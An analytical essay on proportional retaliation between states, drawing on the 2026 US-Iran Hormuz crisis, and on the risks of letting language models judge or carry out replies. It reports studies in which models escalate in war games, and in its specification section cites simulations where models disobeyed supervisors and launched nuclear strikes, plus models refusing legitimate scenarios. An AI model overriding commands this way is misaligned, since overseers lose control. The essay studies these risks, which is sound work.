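A memorandum of 17 June achieved more than the threats had. Under it, Iran was to reopen the strait and resume nuclear talks, and the United States was to end its blockade, waive oil sanctions and release frozen assets. Kelanic (2026) writes in *A security dilemma made worse* that the arrangement collapsed about three weeks later. Kelanic argues more generally that Iran and the United States each mistake the other's defensive measures for preparations to attack, which would make (b) hard to satisfy even with careful announcements.

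Iran did sometimes announce that it had finished. In June, after firing at Israel over attacks on Lebanon, its military headquarters declared that it had delivered "a painful response" and suspended operations, as MEAWW's *Iran pauses attacks after Trump tells Israel and Tehran to ‘stop shooting’* reported. It warned of much harsher action if the attacks continued, including in southern Lebanon. Iran had let Israel know where it thought the exchange stood, but because the warning covered southern Lebanon, fighting between Israel and Hezbollah, the Lebanese group allied with Iran, could restart the exchange without any new attack on Iran itself.

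Later that month the two sides again disagreed about who had struck first. Washington accused Iran of attacking a cargo ship in the strait and struck Iranian territory, and Iran then hit American sites in the Gulf. Iranian state media presented Iran's attack as a response to the American strikes, according to Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026). The Irish Times' *More trouble in the Strait* (2026) reported on 29 June that both sides had agreed to stop their strikes, but they were fighting again by the second week of July.

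The United States also changed its explanation of its reply. Associated Press' *Tehran threatens to halt all Mideast energy exports* (2026) reports that it reimposed its blockade on 14 July in response to attacks on commercial ships. The Straits Times' *Trump resumes Iran port blockade and threatens strikes on energy targets* (2026) reports that Trump threatened the same day to hit power plants and bridges unless Iran resumed negotiations. In March he had made almost the same threat over the strait. He also said that month that air strikes would go on until he said "it's enough", according to RFE/RL's *Trumps Says Strikes On Iran To Continue*. An Iranian official who wanted to end the strikes could not have told from these statements which act to stop.

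A pause in late July did not last either. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran* (2026) lists several exchanges up to 11 September in which the reply hit a different kind of target. US forces struck positions on Larak Island that they said Iran was using to lay mines, and Iran fired missiles at two bases in Jordan. Later, the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers after attempted missile attacks on a warship. Iran said it had then fired at a base in Jordan and attacked ten commercial ships.

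By 3 December the United States and Iran were doing most of their damage at sea. CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz* reported that the American blockade had turned back or redirected 163 vessels, while Iran said mines had struck several tankers using the strait without its permission. Trump called the blockade a success achieved "without even using major force". Iran might reasonably judge it by the trade it lost instead, as Japan judged the 1941 asset freeze.

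### Warning signs for the next reply

The table sets the closest match in each exchange beside the largest mismatch.

| Exchange | Closest match | Largest mismatch | Main difficulty in ending it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US oil freeze, 1941 | No fighting | A threat to all of Japan's forces | Unclear what would restore the oil | War within five months |
| Hamas cyber unit, 2019 | The unit held responsible | A bomb for a failed hack | None specific to the strike | A truce the next day |
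| US-China tariffs, 2025 | The rate | Three times as much trade on one side | Export licences had no equivalent | Tariff cuts, then new disputes |
| Al Udeid, 2025 | The claimed number of weapons | Damage | Later attacks on Iran | A ceasefire, then war after eight months |
| Ras Laffan, 2026 | The industry | The owner and the repair time | The promise did not bind Israel in practice | Another strike after 19 days |

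These cases cannot prove that a poor match causes escalation or that a good one prevents it. They are well known partly because of what followed, while exchanges that ended quietly attract less attention. Nobody can know what Japan would have done with a small oil allowance, or what the United States would have done if Iran had hit Al Udeid without warning. The cases also differ in many ways at once. Iran's reply at Al Udeid was smaller than the offence, came with a warning and followed a raid that was already over. Any of these might explain the ceasefire, as might the damage to Iran's forces or American pressure on Israel. The two Iranian cases are also not independent, because Iranian leaders drew on the first when they planned for the second.

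The cases can show an adviser where to look for trouble. In 1941 and in the Hormuz dispute, the two governments started their accounts at different dates, and the injured side had not settled on one act that would end its response. At Ras Laffan, the state that suffered the reply could not stop the offence, and the man who promised to prevent a repeat did not prevent it. Two of the replies also did harm that would be hard to undo. Rebuilding a gas plant takes much longer than removing a tariff, which negotiators can do in a weekend.

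B can check its four options for these signs before it acts. It should first find out whether A regards the blackout as an answer to something B did earlier. If so, B may have to address that grievance separately, because even a proportionate reply would leave A believing it was entitled to respond again. The trade measures are the easiest to end. B could announce that they answer the blackout, name the payment that would settle the matter, and lift them the day A pays. B could also end a short period of satellite jamming on a stated date, provided A believes B will keep to it. B could announce that a missile strike would be its only one, but it could not undo the ten deaths, and A might treat them as the start of a new exchange.

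## Leaving the judgement to an AI model

B's officials could hand part of this judgement to a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to write answers and recommendations. The model could estimate how much harm the blackout did, list possible replies, rank them, or choose one and carry it out. Officials can check an estimate of the harm before anyone acts on it, but if the model chooses and carries out the reply itself, they can check its decision only afterwards.

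Military planners have mostly discussed using models to inform commanders. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a US command-and-control plan that relies on AI mainly to organise and analyse incoming information. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, imagine a staff officer giving a model data on Russian troop movements and asking for ways to deter an attack. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. But models may shape the options leaders see, as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*.

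The list of options can affect how a model ranks them. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a clearly inferior investment portfolio to a menu routinely changed models' odds of choosing one original portfolio over another. If the same happens with replies to an attack, B's staff could change a model's preference between the trade measures and the satellite jamming by adding a clearly inferior fifth option.

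### What the crisis simulations measured

Several later studies build on a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues. Elbaum and Panter describe its design and reuse part of it. The same model played all eight invented countries, choosing from 27 actions over 14 simulated days. Each action had a severity score, from −2 for de-escalation, such as starting peace talks, to 60 for nuclear escalation. All five models tested escalated at first, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted when they would do so.

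Scores like these don't measure whether a response matches its provocation, because they rate only the act. An unprovoked cyberattack scores the same as one that responds to an equally damaging cyberattack. A model that matched every injury exactly would therefore look more dangerous than one that ignored them all. Adding up the scores has the same problem as adding up Goldstein's weights, since thirty offers of talks would cancel out one nuclear strike.

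Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models chose from 30 options adapted from Kahn's ladder. They saw descriptions of the options but not their values, which ran from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (strategic nuclear war). In 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight options below zero, not even a minimal concession. The mildest option they chose, returning to the start line (0), made up 6.9 per cent of choices. After a nuclear-level move (a nuclear alert or anything above it), the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

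Deadlines made GPT-5.2 escalate further, raising the median of its highest action in each game from 175 to 900 on Payne's scale. Late in one game with a deadline, it went from an action rated 80 to an expanded nuclear campaign rated 725, which it called "a controlled but decisive matching move". An accident built into the game then turned the campaign into all-out nuclear war. The passage Payne quotes doesn't name any quantity that the campaign matched, and Payne's scale can't be used to identify one because it ranks acts without measuring the damage done.

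Jensen and colleagues put 151 scenarios to eight models five times each, with the answer options in random order. Half of the scenarios concerned escalation and offered five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. All five runs produced the same answer on only 43 per cent of these scenarios. On 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs but not in others. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often (1.9 per cent of the time).

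The advice also depended on which state the model was advising. On average, the models recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time for North Korea and 10 per cent of the time for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and some of the differences in advice may be appropriate. They did not set correct answers and had no human answers for comparison, so their results cannot show which recommendations were proportionate. B could use their method and ask its own question several times, with and without the countries' names, before relying on any answer.

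Severity scales become harder to defend when they cover several domains. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of students in four crisis simulations, rating economic, security and political actions on a single six-level scale. All six models chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, and severity did not differ significantly between the three domains overall. The similarity across domains shows only that the models picked options with similar ratings. It does not establish that they treat the domains evenly, because the study did not test whether an "extreme" sanction does as much harm as an "extreme" military move.

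The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) treats a cyber response as a middle option, below the use of force, based on earlier research into cyber escalation. On this scale, a cyberattack on A's grid would count as milder than the missile strike even if it killed more people. The scale therefore includes a judgement about how cyberattacks compare with force before any model answers a question.

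### How the wording changes the advice

Elbaum and Panter tested whether users could make a model less escalatory without technical training. They ran Rivera's neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, ten times for each setting. The average escalation score was 6.37 before any changes. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, from 1 to 0.01 cut the score by 48 per cent. Telling the model to write down de-escalation strategies before acting cut it by 57 per cent, while adding a short summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8 per cent.

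The paper concludes that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. The results show that some of the escalation in earlier tests came from the settings and instructions, at least for this model, but not that the calmer advice was more proportionate. A prompt that halved the severity of every reply would improve the score even if the original replies had been proportionate.

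The way a prompt describes a dispute can also have a large effect on a model's choices. Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, had eight models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in a dispute over Greenland. In the English-language games, 10.7 per cent of choices were escalatory when the prompt had no special emphasis, 10.9 per cent when it stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination, and 28.6 per cent when it presented American coercion as a real possibility.

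The exact percentages are unreliable. The number of choices analysed implies that the percentages are based on all 2,572 English games, but when Adl and Williams checked those games, they attributed 317 to a mock program instead of a real model and could not classify another 70. The rise under the coercion prompt is more convincing because it appeared for all eight models. Their measure also counts a military build-up, economic pressure and an aggressive speech as one escalatory choice each, so it does not show how a tariff compares with a threat of force.

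B would face this problem before asking for any recommendation. A model could give different advice about the same six-hour blackout depending on whether the intelligence summary calls it "coercion" or "a breach of B's sovereignty".

### Tests closer to proportionality

A direct test of matching would vary the size of an injury and check whether the recommended reply grew and shrank with it. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the nearest military test, instead measures compliance with the laws of war. It gave nine models 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945. Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 92 per cent of the decisions that tested those laws, compared with 31 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, making up 38 per cent of all violations.

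"Disproportionate" here refers to the rule on civilian harm, which doesn't depend on the size of any earlier attack. Two other tests also leave out the earlier attack. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) counts how often models choose civilian targets, or targets with both civilian and military uses. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) has 519 questions based on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. A model could do well on all three tests and still badly misjudge how large a response to a blackout should be.

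In *Outraged AI* (2025), Liu, Dai and colleagues had people and four AI models observe a game in which one player divided 30 points with another. The observer could give up some of its own 10 points to wipe out the divider's earnings. People punished more often as the division became more unequal. The models punished far more often at 16:14 than at 15:15, but hardly more often at 20:10 than at 16:14. The penalty was always the same size, so the game tested whether models punish, not how much. A model with this pattern might recommend retaliation as readily after a six-minute blackout as after a six-hour one.

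*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports on a game in which players contribute to a common fund and can punish one another. The punishment an agent gave in one round was almost unrelated to the punishment it had received in the round before, with correlations between −0.13 and +0.12. Shergill's volunteers, by contrast, were at least trying to return the same force.

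The models Liu tested, including GPT-3.5, are old, and most of the others in these studies now have successors. Jensen and colleagues limit their findings to the versions they tested. The percentages may therefore be out of date, but even with a better model, a severity score would not measure whether a response matches what provoked it.

### The prices a model puts on harm

A model that converts deaths, pain and money into one unit needs an exchange rate, and if its instructions don't contain one, its answers will imply one. *Utility Engineering* (2025) measures these rates by having a model make many comparisons and calculating how much of one thing it treats as equal to another. GPT-4o valued lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. An adviser with such rates would give different weight to the same number of deaths depending on where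 they happened.

Different models can also put very different prices on the same discomfort. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) reports how much money models required to accept various discomforts. For a painful stimulus at half the tolerance threshold, four models began to accept at between €1 and €5, while GPT-4o required almost €150. Two governments using different models could disagree this much even before learning anything about each other.

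Even a single model can change how much of one outcome it would trade for another, depending on the task. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to compare 50 outcomes, either directly or while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. For the typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across these tasks was 2.47 times the lowest. The rate between money and human life varied by a factor of 1.89.

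A change of that size would reverse the comparison between the blackout and the missile strike. If a model's value for a death rose from $10 million to $18.9 million, the strike would go from $35 million smaller than the injury to $36 million larger, just because someone had asked for a press article instead of a memo.

### A specification for the blackout case

B can prevent some of these problems by setting the important assumptions before asking for advice. In the specification below, B instructs a model to prepare trade measures. The range for A's exchange rates is invented, and B's analysts would have to estimate the real one from A's statements and past behaviour.

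| Item | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Legal rule | Treat the reply as a countermeasure to obtain reparation. Exclude anything that amounts to force. |
| Units | Report deaths, hours without power per home, and lost profit separately. Do not convert deaths into money. |
| A's exchange rates | Assume that A treats each dollar of profit lost to trade measures as equal to between $0.80 and $1.20 of blackout damage. |
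| Ceiling | No expected deaths, and no more than $120 million of lost profit over the whole dispute. |
| Aim | $100 million of lost profit, spread over six months. |
| Stopping condition | Lift the measures when A pays the compensation that ministers have demanded, or after six months. Propose no further reply unless there is a new attack. |
| Decisions for people | Who was responsible, how to count the deaths, whether to use force, whether to change these limits, and whether to act at all. |

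Without the legal rule, a model might choose the response that is the closest match in dollars. If each death is valued at the US Department of Transportation's figure, the closest match is the missile strike, so the model would recommend it even if B had no right to use force. Writing the rule down may help, because Li and colleagues found that models that identified more of the legal limits in a scenario also complied with more of them.

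If the units are missing, the model has to guess whether "$100 million" means sales or profit, and a wrong guess could make the measures ten times too large or too small. It would also have to assign its own monetary value to the two deaths.

If B leaves out A's exchange rates, the model will probably assume that A values everything as B does. General forecasts of A's behaviour would not supply those rates. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), a model estimated an 80 per cent chance that Iran would retaliate militarily for a strike and predicted that the retaliation would be "calibrated". Such a forecast may help with planning, but it doesn't show how much damage Iran would regard as equal to the strike.

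### Two systems that follow the same rule

Suppose A and B each instruct an AI system to cause exactly as much harm as its own side has received. B's system treats a dollar lost to trade measures as equal to a dollar of blackout damage, while A's treats it as equal to $1.50 of blackout damage. A attacks first, and both systems measure the damage perfectly.

| Round | B's loss from A's cyberattack | A's loss from B's trade measures |
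|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120 million | $120 million |
| 2 | $180 million | $180 million |
| 3 | $270 million | $270 million |
| 4 | $405 million | $405 million |

Each system's records would show that it had never exceeded the harm it received. An auditor who checked only one system would find no error, because the growth comes from the difference between the two rates. Even if both sides bought the same model, their rates could still differ, since Trhlik and colleagues found that a model's rates change with the task it is given.

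Aiming to cause less harm than was received slows this growth. If both systems aimed at five-sixths of the harm received, as B's specification does in the first round, each round would multiply the harm by about 1.04 instead of 1.5. If only B's system did this, the harm would still grow by a quarter each round. B's estimate of A's rate was also too low in this example, because the specification allowed for at most $1.20.

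The ceiling therefore has to be a fixed sum. If B had set it at 100 per cent of the latest injury, the ceiling would have risen to $405 million by the fourth round and blocked nothing. With a limit of $120 million for the whole dispute, the system would have only $20 million left after a first reply of $100 million. It would have to stop and refer the decision to ministers, who might raise the limit but would at least notice that the dispute was growing.

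Without the stopping condition, measures that cost A $100 million every six months would cost it $600 million over three years. They could also continue after A had paid, when countermeasures are no longer lawful. The models in Payne's games never made a concession, so B should not count on a model to suggest lifting the measures unprompted. The model might also treat a complaint or a small tariff from A as a new injury and propose another reply.

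If B does not reserve some decisions for people, the model may treat the statement "A is responsible" as true and calculate a careful reply against the wrong country. A written instruction may not stop the model from acting. Fujimoto and Benz describe simulations by Xu and colleagues in which models disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. It would be safer not to connect the model to any system that can impose a tariff or launch a cyber operation.

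B's staff must also be able to do the work themselves, because a model may refuse it. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4 per cent of the WARBENCH scenarios, and refusals depended partly on the region. The three commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused a scenario set in the former Soviet Union.

### The case for and against machine judgement

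The best argument for using a model is that people are inconsistent too. In *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran gave models a dispute in which the law pointed to either one American state's rules on damages or another's. The models mostly followed the law and were not swayed by which party deserved more sympathy. In the original experiment, neither the law nor sympathy had influenced 61 professional judges. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compares how people and models answered 25 questions of legal judgement. The spread of answers differed significantly between people and models on 20 of them, and the models' answers were often much closer together.

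This kind of consistency could help a government whose cyber specialists and military planners each compare an act only with others of its own type. One model can apply the same calculation to the blackout and all four replies. It can also show each step, so that a minister can see which figure determines the result, and redo the calculation with a death valued at $5 million or $20 million.

However, models were much less consistent in the nuclear scenarios, where the five runs usually did not all agree. Even consistent answers may leave ministers unaware of a risk. If ten officials disagree widely about what would be an equal reply, their disagreement is a warning that A may not accept B's view of it. Ten nearly identical answers from a model would give no such warning, although A might still reject them.

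Models may also be weak at the part of the judgement that isn't arithmetic. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European human rights cases, found the models' analysis of proportionality shallow. In a case about printouts sent to a prisoner, the Court accepted that checking large numbers of them would unreasonably burden prison staff. Both models scored poorly on that step. The Court was weighing a restriction against its purpose, while B's lawyers must weigh a reply against an injury, but they need to make the same kind of practical comparison.

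The better B's specification is, the less B needs a model for the arithmetic. A spreadsheet can multiply a profit margin by the value of exports and will give the same answer every time. A model could be more useful for reading thousands of damage reports, finding trade measures that B's staff had missed, or pointing out an assumption they had not written down. Officials can check that work against the reports and the trade figures, but they have no record against which to check a model's answer about what A would accept as equal.
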